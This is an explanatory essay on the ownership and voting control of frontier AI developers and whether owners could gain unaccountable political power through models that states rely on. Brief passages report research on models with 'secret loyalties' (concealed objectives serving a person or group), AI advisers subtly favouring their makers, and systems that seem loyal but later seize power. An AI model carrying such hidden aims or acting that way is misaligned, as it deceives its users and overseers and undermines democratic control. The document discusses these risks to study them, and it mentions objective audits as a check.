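# Who owns frontier AI, and the political control that ownership could give

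## Ownership, control and the argument that they bring political power

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (also called xAI). They are businesses with shareholders, boards and chief executives, and governments have begun to rely on their products. Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?* recounts that in July 2025 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to gain permission to run its models on classified US government networks.

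This has raised the worry that the people who control these companies could use the models to gain political power that no voter, parliament or court gave them. They would be filling a gap that *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) calls a "political community deficit", meaning that no democratic body has the authority to settle the principles that govern how AI behaves, and companies settle them on their own judgment.

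### Four things that "owning" a company can mean

People make all of a company's decisions, but corporate law can make it hard to tell which people. Someone who "owns" an AI company may have a claim on its profits and sale value, which is economic ownership, or enough votes to decide shareholder votes, which is voting control. They may also have the power to appoint directors, or direct the daily work, including what goes into a model's training and when it is released.

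In the simplest company, ownership and control go together. The Delaware Code's *§ 212. Voting rights of stockholders*, which applies to the many large US companies incorporated in the state, gives each share one vote unless the company's charter provides otherwise. The Code's *§ 151. Classes and series of stock* allows classes of shares with full, limited or no voting powers, and an opinion from the Delaware Courts describes a structure in which one class carries votes and nothing else. Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, found unequal voting rights in about 10% of US companies going public in 2000 and about 35% in 2025, with the recent wave concentrated in founder-led technology firms. At SpaceX, their most prominent example, Elon Musk has about 42% of the cash-flow rights and more than 80% of the votes.

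Shareholders can vote, but they do not run the company, as Open Casebook, an online law textbook, points out. The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* places management with the board. Shareholders elect the directors, the directors hire and fire the executives, and the executives direct the staff. An owner who wants something changed has to work through people whom the owner can replace but who have legal duties of their own. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, directors may not put a personal motive above the company's interests, although courts will generally leave a business decision alone if most of the directors had no conflicting interest and made it carefully and in good faith.

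Each of the four powers can belong to a different party, as in an invented company, Fellmere AI. Pension funds and small investors hold 100 million Class A shares, which carry one vote each and the whole claim on profits. The founder, now retired, holds 20 million Class B shares with ten votes each and no claim on profits, and so casts 200 million of the 300 million votes. A charitable trust holds a third class of share whose only right is to elect three of the five directors. The chief executive owns no shares but decides what Fellmere's models learn and when to release them.

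Suppose the founder wants the models to go easier on one political party. He can fill the two remaining board seats and block a merger that needs the shareholders' consent. He cannot dismiss the trust's three directors, because under § 141 only the class that elected a director can remove that director without cause. He can ask the chief executive to make the change, but she has no duty to obey him. The trust's directors could replace her, but they would have to hold a meeting and give a reason they are willing to record in the minutes. She could order the change herself the same day, and the board might learn of it much later or never. The investors receive all the profits but can do little except sell their shares.

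Delaware law recognises several sources of control. For transactions in which a powerful shareholder has a personal stake, § 144 of the Delaware Code defines a "controlling stockholder" as anyone who holds a majority of the votes for the board or can install a majority of its members. The definition also covers a holder of at least a third of the votes whose authority over the management gives the same power in practice. On a plain reading, Fellmere has two controlling stockholders, the founder and the trust, and the person who commands the training is not one. Real companies often divide these powers among fewer people. Adams and Ferreira found that founders served as chief executive more often in companies with unequal votes, which gives one person at least two of the four powers.

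### From the training run to the government office

How much any of these people could do with a model depends on how a developer makes it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the work into six stages. Staff first collect and filter the data. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples of text and other material. In post-training, staff shape its behaviour by training it on chosen examples and by rewarding some kinds of output and penalising others. Engineers then build the model into a product, with filters that block certain inputs or outputs. They can also give it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The company then releases the product and continues to adjust it, often through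 further training that does not repeat the expensive pre-training.

A decision from the top could take effect at any of these points. It could change which sources the data filters drop, which answers earn a reward in post-training, or what the developer's model specification (the published statement of how its models should behave) says. It could also add a sentence to the system prompt, which takes minutes. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, so anyone who looks only at the release will miss the earlier choices that produced it. The paper also separates technical control (whether anyone can in fact monitor, constrain or stop a system) from institutional control (whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to use those means). The paper is concerned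 with stopping a system, but the distinction applies equally well to steering one. For example, an engineer may be able to rewrite a system prompt without having the authority to do so, while a majority shareholder may have the influence to get it changed but lack the technical knowledge to change it.

A state deploys a model when its officials, soldiers or software use it for the state's work. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act distinguishes the "provider", which develops a system, from the "deployer", which uses it under its own authority and can be a public agency. The use may be limited, as when a civil servant asks a chatbot to summarise a report, or extensive, as when an agency's software passes case files to a model and acts on its output. Lawfare, citing the US Government Accountability Office, reports that federal agencies are deploying language models in a growing range of operations.

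A government agency can deploy a model without possessing it. In December 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued rules for agencies that buy language models. Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) reports that OMB told agencies not to demand a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. When an agency buys through a reseller, the information it gets and the chance of a direct fix depend on whether the original developer is willing to cooperate. A state has supplier dependence if it could not replace such a supplier quickly without losing an important function.

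The same rules show that the government already worries about political bias in the models it buys. Vought (2025), the Office's director, wrote *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* to carry out a presidential order that the models agencies buy be free of "harmful ideological biases or social agendas". Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025) explains that an agency may ask the vendor about pre-training, post-training and system prompts, depending on the planned use. Vought is concerned with political slant, a consistent tilt in a model's answers towards one side of political questions, whatever its source, whereas the argument about owners supposes that a particular person might introduce it.

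### The argument in five premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. A few people have decisive control over the frontier developers.
2. Those people have financial or political motives to use that control.
3. They can shape how the models behave on political matters.
4. States rely on the models for functions that carry power.
5. The shaping could escape notice, or escape correction after somebody noticed it.

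Therefore the owners could gain political power that nobody granted them.

"Power" here can mean the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, even when others resist, a definition that Stead and Hobbs borrow from the sociologist Max Weber in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. The phrase "nobody granted" matters too. Owners' authority over their own company is lawful and ordinary, and so is a state's authority over its officials. The conclusion describes the owners' authority turning into a share of the state's without anyone having decided that it should.

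The argument depends partly on each premise. If states do not rely on the AI (4), the owner's influence is closer to that of a newspaper owner, whose readers are free to buy another paper. If states can detect the influence and act against it (5), the likely outcome is a scandal and a cancelled contract. If owners cannot shape political behaviour (3), they can still use the cruder method of cutting off the service, which Fried treats as a source of strategic leverage in its own right. If owners have no motive (2), they leave the capacity unused, at least until the company changes hands.

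An argument with five premises is also easy to overrate. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be only about 33%. They are probably not independent, since a state that relies heavily on a model will also find the model harder to correct. The conclusion is modest, however, because it concerns only what owners could do. A person can accept it without believing that any owner has tried.

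The careers organisation 80,000 Hours illustrates the whole chain in its profile *Extreme power concentration* with a made-up company, Apex AI. Apex supplies a government council with its security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. The advisers subtly favour Apex, and the models available to outsiders are too weak to detect it. The story is set in the 2030s and assumes that AI has automated AI research, so it does not count as evidence. The profile adds that AI advisers might come to favour their makers simply because nobody thought about how the training would skew them, a possibility the five premises do not capture well. This partiality would benefit even an owner who had never asked for it.

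The conclusion covers a wide range, from bias in one ministry's briefing papers to control over a country. Stead and Hobbs define the far end of this range, extreme AI-driven power concentration, as a scenario in which AI enables one actor or a small group to gain enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, in an order that sustains itself and that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. The power may be economic, political or military, or it may be power over what people know and believe. The five premises mainly concern the first part of this definition, acquiring power through AI. An owner could fulfil all five and still be far from disempowering most people or entrenching the result.

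*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also argues that concentration by itself does not establish catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) attempts such an explanation for the outright seizure of a state. Its explanation relies partly on secret loyalties, which are concealed objectives built into a model to advance a particular person or group. It states that its scenarios need systems much more capable than those that existed when it was published in April 2025.

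### Three neighbouring worries

People often confuse this argument with the fear of monopoly. A monopolist does harm through prices, terms and lack of choice, and can do so openly, with an even-handed model. Both arguments therefore assume that customers, including states, rely on a few suppliers (premise 4), and both involve financial motives (part of premise 2), but the fear of monopoly requires neither political shaping (premise 3) nor concealment (premise 5). It shares premise 1 only in a different form, because it counts companies, while the argument about owners counts people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, describes an oligopoly of five companies, which leaves open how many individuals control them. Five evenly matched rivals, each controlled by one person, would satisfy premise 1 without any monopoly. A single dominant company with thousands of small shareholders and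 nobody in charge of them would be a monopoly that doesn't satisfy premise 1.

Economic and political power do overlap. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that concentration is "not merely a competition issue" because it creates dependencies that governments find difficult to escape. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, imagines people handing more and more decisions to tools owned by the top two AI companies. In this example, the two companies' de facto influence grows without anyone having to plan it.

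A different fear is that AI systems will pursue goals of their own, which may surprise their developers as much as anyone. Like the argument about owners, this fear assumes that states rely on models (4), and it uses a version of premise 5 in which the system's own goal goes unnoticed. It does not depend on who holds the shares (1) or what they want (2). The two differ on premise 3, because the argument about owners assumes that training works well enough to give a model the behaviour its makers want, whereas the fear of runaway AI assumes that it may not. Forethought nevertheless sees a danger from human plotters whether or not training works, since someone might stage a coup with systems that only seemed loyal and later took power for themselves. 80,000 Hours notes that doubts about whether an AI would stay obedient might deter such plotters. It also expects audits of a model's objectives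 to help against both dangers, because an auditor can search for a hidden aim without knowing who put it there.

Finally, governments may misuse AI themselves. This worry relies on premise 4 unchanged and on versions of premises 2, 3 and 5 in which officials replace owners. Officials have the motives and order the shaping, and citizens and courts fail to notice or correct it. Only premise 1 is unnecessary, because a president could demand that every AI system in the executive branch put presidential directives first, as in one of Forethought's scenarios, without owning any part of an AI company.

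Of the three worries, this one has the remedies that conflict most directly with remedies against owners. 80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. The early 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon involved a similar conflict. Anthropic's contract barred the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the company refused to drop those limits. The limits restrain a government that might abuse the models, but on the Pentagon's view, as Fried reconstructs it, they also give company executives a degree of operational authority that traditionally belongs to elected leaders and military commanders.

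## Who controls the frontier developers

The argument's first premise is that a few people have decisive control over the frontier developers. Two of them, SpaceX and Anthropic, sold shares to the public in 2026, and US law required them to disclose beforehand how voting power was divided. Their filings are better evidence than is available for most private companies, and the two companies' voting arrangements differ a great deal.

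### The arithmetic of ten-vote shares

Founders who keep control of a listed company usually do so through multi-class shares, which carry unequal voting power. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, as did 41% of all new listings. That is somewhat more than Adams and Ferreira counted, and about four times the average for the previous 45 years.

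A common version gives each of the founder's shares ten votes. Let *e* be the founder's fraction of all the shares, and suppose that everyone else's shares carry one vote. For every 100 shares in existence, the founder casts 1,000*e* votes and the others cast 100(1 − *e*). The founder's share of the votes is therefore

10*e* / (10*e* + 1 − *e*) = 10*e* / (9*e* + 1).

The founder has a majority when 10*e* exceeds 1 − *e*, which means *e* must be greater than 1/11, or about 9.1%. A founder who owns 10% of the company has 52.6% of the votes, one who owns 20% has 71.4%, and one who owns 40% has 87%.

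Ten-vote shares generally become one-vote shares when the holder sells them, so the same formula applies as a founder sells. A founder who starts with 40% of the company in ten-vote shares can sell three quarters of them, keep 10% of the company, and still outvote all other shareholders combined.

Some companies also issue shares with no vote, which further reduces the stake a founder needs for control. If non-voting shares make up a fraction *n* of the company and the founder owns none of them, the founder needs *e* > (1 − *n*)/11. If *n* is 45%, just over 5% of the company is enough.

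The formula gives an upper limit on a founder's voting power. A founder has less if some of their shares carry only one vote, or if other people also hold ten-vote shares.

### SpaceX

SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company, became a frontier developer on 2 February 2026, when it took over xAI, the maker of the Grok models. xAI had taken over the owner of the social network X in March 2025. Elon Musk already controlled all three companies, and SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) accounts for both mergers as deals between businesses under common control.

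When SpaceX first filed for a listing, on 20 May 2026, Musk held 12.3% of the one-vote Class A shares and 93.6% of the ten-vote Class B shares. Together these gave him 85.1% of the votes, according to investingLive (2026), which cited the filing, and Fortune (2026), which gave rounded figures. On 3 June SpaceX projected that he would have about 82.4% after the sale, or 82.3% if the banks running it used their full option to take extra shares. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts the proceeds at $75 billion at first and $85.7 billion with that option. The banks therefore did take extra shares, and the lower projection is probably more accurate.

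The Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a protest letter from an association of pension funds and other large investors, gives a higher figure, with Musk's share rising to 88.4%. But the cover of the filing the letter cites gives 82.4%, and selling new one-vote shares should reduce his percentage.

If Musk held the 42% economic stake that Adams and Ferreira reported entirely in ten-vote shares, and nobody else had any, the formula would give him 88% of the votes. His actual share is lower because he also owns about 850 million one-vote shares and other people own some of the ten-vote Class B shares.

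Musk could keep control of SpaceX's board even if new share issues cut his overall vote below half. As long as a single Class B share exists, the Class B holders, voting by themselves, elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, and Musk has most of the Class B. On a board of nine, he could choose five directors this way. For now he can choose the other four too, because whoever has most of the combined votes fills those seats. Musk is also the chairman, chief executive and chief technical officer, and only the Class B holders can remove him from the board or from his positions as chairman and chief executive. He could lose this control by selling shares, and SpaceX warns investors that another holder might then obtain a majority of the Class B and take over.

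Nasdaq, where SpaceX's shares trade, calls a business like this a "controlled company", meaning that one person or group has more than half of the votes for directors. Nasdaq does not require such a company to have a majority of independent directors, or fully independent committees to nominate directors and set executives' pay. SpaceX told investors it would use some of these exemptions.

SpaceX shareholders who object have little recourse to the courts. The company moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so Delaware's rules on controlling stockholders do not govern its internal affairs. Shareholders who believe that directors have harmed a company normally sue on its behalf, which is called a derivative suit. At SpaceX, only holders of at least 3% of the shares may do this, a stake worth about $53 billion at the offer price. Under the bylaws, other disputes go to a Texas business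 court or to arbitration, and the Council of Institutional Investors objects that the bylaws also rule out class actions and juries.

A plaintiff who gets past all this must also rebut Texas law's presumption that directors and officers acted in good faith and on an informed basis. To do so, the plaintiff must prove a breach of duty that involved fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law. An instruction to tilt Grok's political answers would be hard to fit into any of these categories, unless it broke a statute or the company had lied about it to investors.

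Shareholders have no better route through the annual meeting. To put forward a proposal there, other than a board nomination or a procedural motion, a shareholder must have held 3% of the voting shares for six months and must solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. Shareholders other than Musk hold less than 18% of the votes in total, so none of them can meet the second condition without soliciting Musk.

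Among the US companies, SpaceX most clearly supports the first premise, because economic ownership, votes, board appointments and daily management are all concentrated in Elon Musk.

### Anthropic

Anthropic divides these powers among several groups. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term good of humanity. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares. The public can buy only Class A shares, which carry one vote each.

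Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly own the Founder LLC, which holds the company's single Class F share. The share has no claim on profits, but it always carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, however many other shares Anthropic issues. General matters include electing some directors, but not those a separate trust elects.

Each founder who remains in the LLC has one vote on how to use the share, according to Financial Express. With all seven present, four can direct it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, would need two of the others: Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish or Christopher Olah. If no majority of founders agrees, Lichtenberg explains, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. This is the only situation where public investors' votes clearly count, because they could then decide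 the matter.

The seven founders also own ordinary Class A shares. At the end of September 2026 they held between 241 million and 245 million each, or about 1.7 billion in total, including some options and, in Dario Amodei's case, some shares that he votes for other people. At the offer price of $83, The Tech Portal valued the company at about $1.1 trillion on the shares then outstanding, or $1.5 trillion with options and similar rights included. Those values imply that the founders together own about 9% to 13% of Anthropic, or 1% to 2% each.

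Each of them has pledged to give away 80% of that. Afterwards the seven would own roughly 2% of the company and still direct 50.1% of the general votes. If their shares carried ten votes each, owning 2% of the company would give them only 17% of the votes. A founder can also keep a say in the Class F vote after giving away 98% of his or her shares.

A second body limits what the founders can do with their votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the single Class T share, which also has no claim on profits and no ordinary vote. It lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board, at present four directors out of seven. The trust has five seats, and Anthropic intends them for people with no financial interest in the company and with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy or social enterprise. In late October 2026 it had four members:

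- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

The founders' 50.1% of the votes decides the other three board seats. The chief executive answers to a board on which the trust's directors have a majority, but the founders can block any merger that needs the shareholders' consent. Fellmere, the invented company, had the same split between a trust with most of the board seats and a founder with most of the votes. Unlike Fellmere's founder, Anthropic's founders still work at the company, and two of them run it.

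The founders can overrule the trust despite its majority if the employees support them, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who examined the filing closely on his blog thezvi. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which have no economic value and carry votes on only a few special matters. An employee's votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so a long-serving employee who has pledged a large holding has more voting power than a recent recruit. The founders would find it much harder to override the trust if the employees sided with it.

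Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic for as long as most of them stay. He also thinks the trust is designed more for good governance than for AI safety. This is one commentator's judgment, but it fits the trustees' careers, which have mostly been in public administration, policy and philanthropy.

The Class F share lapses once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, and the employees' Class E shares lapse with it. Before then, control could narrow to two founders, because two would be a majority if only three remained. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust, which now shares control with the founders, would eventually elect most of the board, and nobody could overrule it.

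Amazon, Google and other strategic partners hold mainly Class N shares, which have the same economic value as Class A shares but no vote except where the law requires one. Class N shares generally become voting shares when a partner sells them to an unrelated buyer. At the offer price, Amazon's and Google's stakes were each worth more than $100 billion. Anthropic has put about another 5% of the company, also as Class N shares, into a Public Benefit Fund that will not vote.

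Anthropic is a controlled company too, because the trust can elect most of its directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report. Anthropic plans to use fewer of the exemptions than SpaceX does. It expects not to have a fully independent nominating committee, but most of its directors are independent, and its audit and pay committees are fully independent.

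Anthropic's Class A shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the proceeds from the IPO at $81.3 billion, a record. The buyers received about 980 million shares, about 7% of those outstanding. They gained almost no say in the company, and Anthropic had told them in advance that Class A holders would generally be unable to affect the result of any vote.

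### OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and DeepSeek

OpenAI began as a charity, and a charity still heads its corporate structure. In October 2025 it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and renamed the charity the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI said at the time that the Foundation held about 26% of the new company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. Any shares issued since will have diluted all three stakes.

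The Foundation's power comes from its right to appoint and remove every director of OpenAI Group, not from the size of its stake. Microsoft has a slightly larger holding but no such right. The Foundation's own directors therefore control the company. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of them in 2025 and owned no shares in it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had legal authority over the charity's assets, set conditions before they let the change go ahead. One condition was that a safety committee of the Foundation could order the company to halt a release.

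Alphabet owns Google DeepMind. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares with ten votes each, while most other investors' shares have one vote or none. According to the company's 2025 filings, the two men together had just over half of the votes, though neither had a majority alone. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has a majority by himself. In 2025 he owned about 13.5% of the company, nearly all of it in ten-vote shares. That works out to 61% of the votes, which is about what Meta reported.

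Company records in early 2025 showed that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, controlled about 84% of the company, enough to control it without special shares. But the Chinese government can put pressure on private companies in ways that don't appear in share registers, so he may have less freedom to act than his stake suggests.

| Developer | Economic ownership | Voting control | Who appoints the board |
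|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (SpaceXAI) | Musk about 42% (Adams and Ferreira) | Musk about 82% after the June 2026 offering (SpaceX) | Musk: a majority through Class B, the rest through his overall vote |
| Anthropic | Seven founders about 9–13% together; Amazon and Google more than $100 billion each | Founder LLC 50.1% of general votes (Anthropic) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven; the founders' vote decides the other three |
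| OpenAI (October 2025) | Foundation about 26%, Microsoft about 27%, employees and others 47% | Less important than the Foundation's special rights | The Foundation appoints and removes all directors |
| Alphabet (2025) | Page and Brin: a minority | Page and Brin just over half together | Page and Brin, if they vote alike |
| Meta (2025) | Zuckerberg about 13.5% | Zuckerberg about 61% | Zuckerberg |
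| DeepSeek (early 2025) | Liang about 84% | Liang, by the same stake | Liang |

About two dozen people control these six companies, alone or together. Musk, Zuckerberg and Liang each control a company alone, and Page and Brin control one as a pair. The rest are Anthropic's seven founders and four trustees and the directors of the OpenAI Foundation. The premise that a few people control the six companies holds if two dozen counts as "a few" and "control" includes control that several people have to exercise together. If control means that one person can decide alone, the premise holds for three of the six.

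### Ties between the companies

The six companies are not entirely separate, because the firms that finance and supply one developer often own, finance or supply another. Customers would have some choice among six companies with separate controllers, but these ties may limit it.

Google trains its own frontier models and holds a large stake in Anthropic. Microsoft, a principal shareholder of OpenAI, joined Alphabet, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and the chip manufacturer TSMC in privately buying $26 billion of Anthropic shares alongside the public offering. These firms also supply Anthropic. According to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, Anthropic plans to buy $111 billion of cloud computing from Google, $110 billion from Amazon and $31 billion from Microsoft, and it cannot cancel most of its cloud contracts. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's total commitments at about $895 billion,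 nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within a year.

SpaceX and Anthropic, the two frontier developers that went public in 2026, are direct competitors, but SpaceX rents Anthropic spare capacity in data centres it built for its own models. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), a Kenyan news site's summary of the filing, reports that Anthropic expects to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceXAI and on Nvidia chips, but does not give separate figures for the two. Musk therefore controls one frontier developer outright and supplies some of the computing that another uses.

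Shared suppliers make it more likely that one shortage or dispute would hurt several developers, but they do not give one person control of what those developers' models say. Anthropic's partners have put tens of billions of dollars into the company but have almost no votes in it, and the trust and the founders choose its directors. A cloud supplier can raise prices when a contract ends, or in an extreme case stop the service, but it has no authority over what Anthropic's staff reward in post-training. Suppliers also depend on their customers. SpaceX warns its investors that some customers for its computing capacity may be losing money and may need outside capital to pay their bills, so it has reason to want those customers to prosper.

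A more serious possibility is that overlapping investors soften competition. A firm with a $100 billion stake in a rival loses money on that stake if it takes the rival's customers, so it may compete a little less hard for them. Weaker competition would matter to the argument about owners if it left governments with fewer real alternatives. The filings are not enough to establish whether competition has weakened, and its pace so far gives little sign of this.

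### How often the lead changes hands

The lead among frontier developers has changed repeatedly since early 2024, as the research institute Epoch AI has documented. If one developer instead stayed far ahead, whoever controlled it would have something nobody else could offer.

In the second half of 2026, for example, the best model changed at least twice in a few months, by Zvi Mowshowitz's account. He writes that in the third quarter users disliked several of Anthropic's releases, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Anthropic then released Opus 5.5, which he considered clearly the best model available, at least until OpenAI's next releases.

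A government that dislikes one owner's politics can therefore usually find a comparable model under someone else's control. This weakens the argument, but less than the number of changes in the lead might suggest, because the lead can pass among the same few companies many times without anyone new gaining control of a leading model. Customers may also stay with a developer that loses the lead. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the quarter when it supposedly fell behind. Some customers may have left, since the whole market was growing fast, but the figure suggests that a developer can lose the lead for a few months without losing its customers.

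Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are a different kind of alternative. A ministry that runs one on its own computers doesn't need the developer's permission, and the developer can't alter that copy or switch it off. Epoch AI has estimated that open models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. That lag hardly matters for summarising reports or sorting case files, but it could matter a lot in cyber defence or weapons development, where an adversary may have the newer model.

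An open model still carries some of its maker's influence, because any slant it acquired in training remains when people download it. One man controls DeepSeek, for example, and he operates under a government with strong views about political content.

### For and against founder control

Founders defend their extra votes as protection for a purpose that investors might otherwise abandon. A fund manager with one-vote shares can press an ordinary company to release products sooner or cut spending that brings in no revenue. An investor who cares only about the share price has a reason to object if safety work delays a release by six months. In a message on listing day, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him: "We will not bend to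 either business or political pressure." The share structure makes this easier to believe, because the investors who might apply business pressure cannot outvote him and his co-founders.

Founder control may also be good for investors. In data going back to 1980, Ritter found that technology companies with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This does not show that the share structure caused the difference, because founders with the most promising companies are also the ones who can demand extra votes. Investor returns also don't measure what a founder does with political influence.

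The Council of Institutional Investors, whose members manage about $5.2 trillion, accepts that founder-led companies can create great value. But it argues that people who supply the money should have votes in proportion to it, because otherwise nobody can hold management to account. It wanted SpaceX to adopt a single class of share, or at least to put a time limit on the unequal votes. Anthropic concedes part of the point in its prospectus, warning that the interests of the trust, the Founder LLC and individual founders may differ from those of other shareholders.

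Views on founder control depend on which pressure a person fears more. People who expect investors to push a developer into recklessness will want founders with enough votes to refuse them. But no share structure can limit a founder to refusing bad advice. The same votes let the founder refuse investors on political matters, which will concern people who worry more about the founder's politics.

For the particular worry about political power, I think the Council's objection is weaker than it first appears.

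Pension funds buy shares for the return, so they would have little reason to complain about a political slant that lost the company no customers, or one they had never heard of. Unequal voting rights do more damage indirectly, by making it easier to restrict the checks that reveal what a company is doing. Independent directors question management, lawsuits force companies to hand over documents, and shareholder proposals make management explain itself in public. SpaceX has restricted all three. Anthropic has kept more of them and added a trust that can dismiss most of the board.

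### Whether votes amount to command

People with full legal control of a company can still fail to get their decisions carried out. In the best-known case, the board of OpenAI's charity, which then had full legal authority over the company, dismissed Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier of computing and its largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

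The staff and the supplier defeated the people with formal control in less than a week. But they acted on behalf of the chief executive, so the case is poor evidence that staff would restrain one. It shows that the person employees follow can control the company, and at many founder-led companies they follow the founder.

Employees have bargaining power. In September 2026, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees and more than $6.6 million in annual revenue per employee. Its founders would need employees' support to overrule the trust. SpaceX acknowledges that none of its key employees has a fixed-term contract, and it lists departures and leadership changes among the risks to its AI business. If enough researchers refused to work on something, neither company could easily replace them.

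That kind of resistance works best against decisions that everyone can see. Hundreds of people knew within hours that OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman. But one engineer may be enough to change a system prompt, and colleagues who never learn of the change cannot threaten to resign over it. A company that rents out data centres also has no particular reason to know what its customer has told a model to say. Courts act only when someone with the right to sue brings a case, and few SpaceX shareholders have that right.

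The gap between holding the votes and directing the company is widest at OpenAI, where the Foundation's directors depend on executives and staff who have defied them before. It is narrower at Anthropic because the founders hold both the votes and the senior jobs, but four of them have to agree and the trust's directors can intervene. SpaceX has almost no gap in law, because Musk can give orders as chief executive and nobody else has the votes to remove him.

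The remaining limit on Musk's control is his time. SpaceX tells investors that he does not work there full-time, as he also runs Tesla and has roles at Neuralink and The Boring Company. Many decisions about how Grok behaves must fall to people below him, who know his opinions and know that he can fire them.

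## Who profits when AI is used in conflict

The argument's second premise is that the people who control the frontier developers have financial or political motives to use that control. Critics often start with war. Armed forces pay for AI, so the owners of AI companies may gain from more fighting, or from more fear of it. The strength of that motive depends on how much the owners earn from armed forces and whether a war would increase those earnings.

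### Five kinds of gain

Strictly speaking, people profit from a conflict only to the extent that it leaves them better off than they would have been without it. Income from armed forces is different, because some of it doesn't depend on conflict. An army that buys an AI tool to process its payroll, for example, would probably have bought it in peacetime too. Companies don't publish how much they gain from a conflict, only their income, which reaches different people by different routes.

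| Gain | Example | Who receives it | Would fighting increase it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct military contracts | The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four AI developers | The company, which pays staff and computing suppliers first | Only if the contract pays by use, or the customer orders more |
| Cloud and data services | Google's and Amazon's work for Israel | The cloud company's shareholders, and the makers of its chips | Yes, if the armed forces store and process more data |
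| Equipment with AI inside | Anduril's drones | The manufacturer, its parts suppliers and its investors | Yes, because armed forces replace what they lose |
| Rising share value | Anduril's valuation | Founders, investors and staff who own shares | Only if investors expect more orders than they did before |
| Access to officials and operational data | Seats on government technology projects | Founders and executives in person, and engineers who learn from the data | Sometimes |

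Contract payments go to a company rather than directly to its owners. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express, so any money from the Pentagon would have gone towards computing and salaries. Its founders gain mainly through the value of their shares, which at the offer price were worth about $20 billion each before their pledged donations. A 1% rise in the share price therefore adds about $200 million to each founder's holding, as much as the company could have received from its whole Pentagon contract.

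### Palantir and Anduril

Military demand most clearly benefits the owners of specialist firms that do not train frontier models. Palantir, for example, which Peter Thiel co-founded, sells software that combines an organisation's scattered data so that staff and AI models can work on it. At first it mainly served governments, in fields such as surveillance and counter-terrorism, according to onvista's *Palantir verdoppelt Umsatz* (2026).

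US government customers supplied $953 million of Palantir's $2.313 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or 41% (Palantir, 2026). Zonebourse's *Palantir dépasse les attentes et relève ses objectifs annuels* gives about half as much, $486 million, for the same quarter a year earlier. Palantir kept 49% of its revenue as net income, so government demand does enrich its shareholders. But the $953 million includes spending by civilian agencies, and American businesses spent slightly more than the government for the first time, at $984 million. Zonebourse also reports a US Army contract worth at most $10 billion, though that maximum is of little use for estimating any one year's income.

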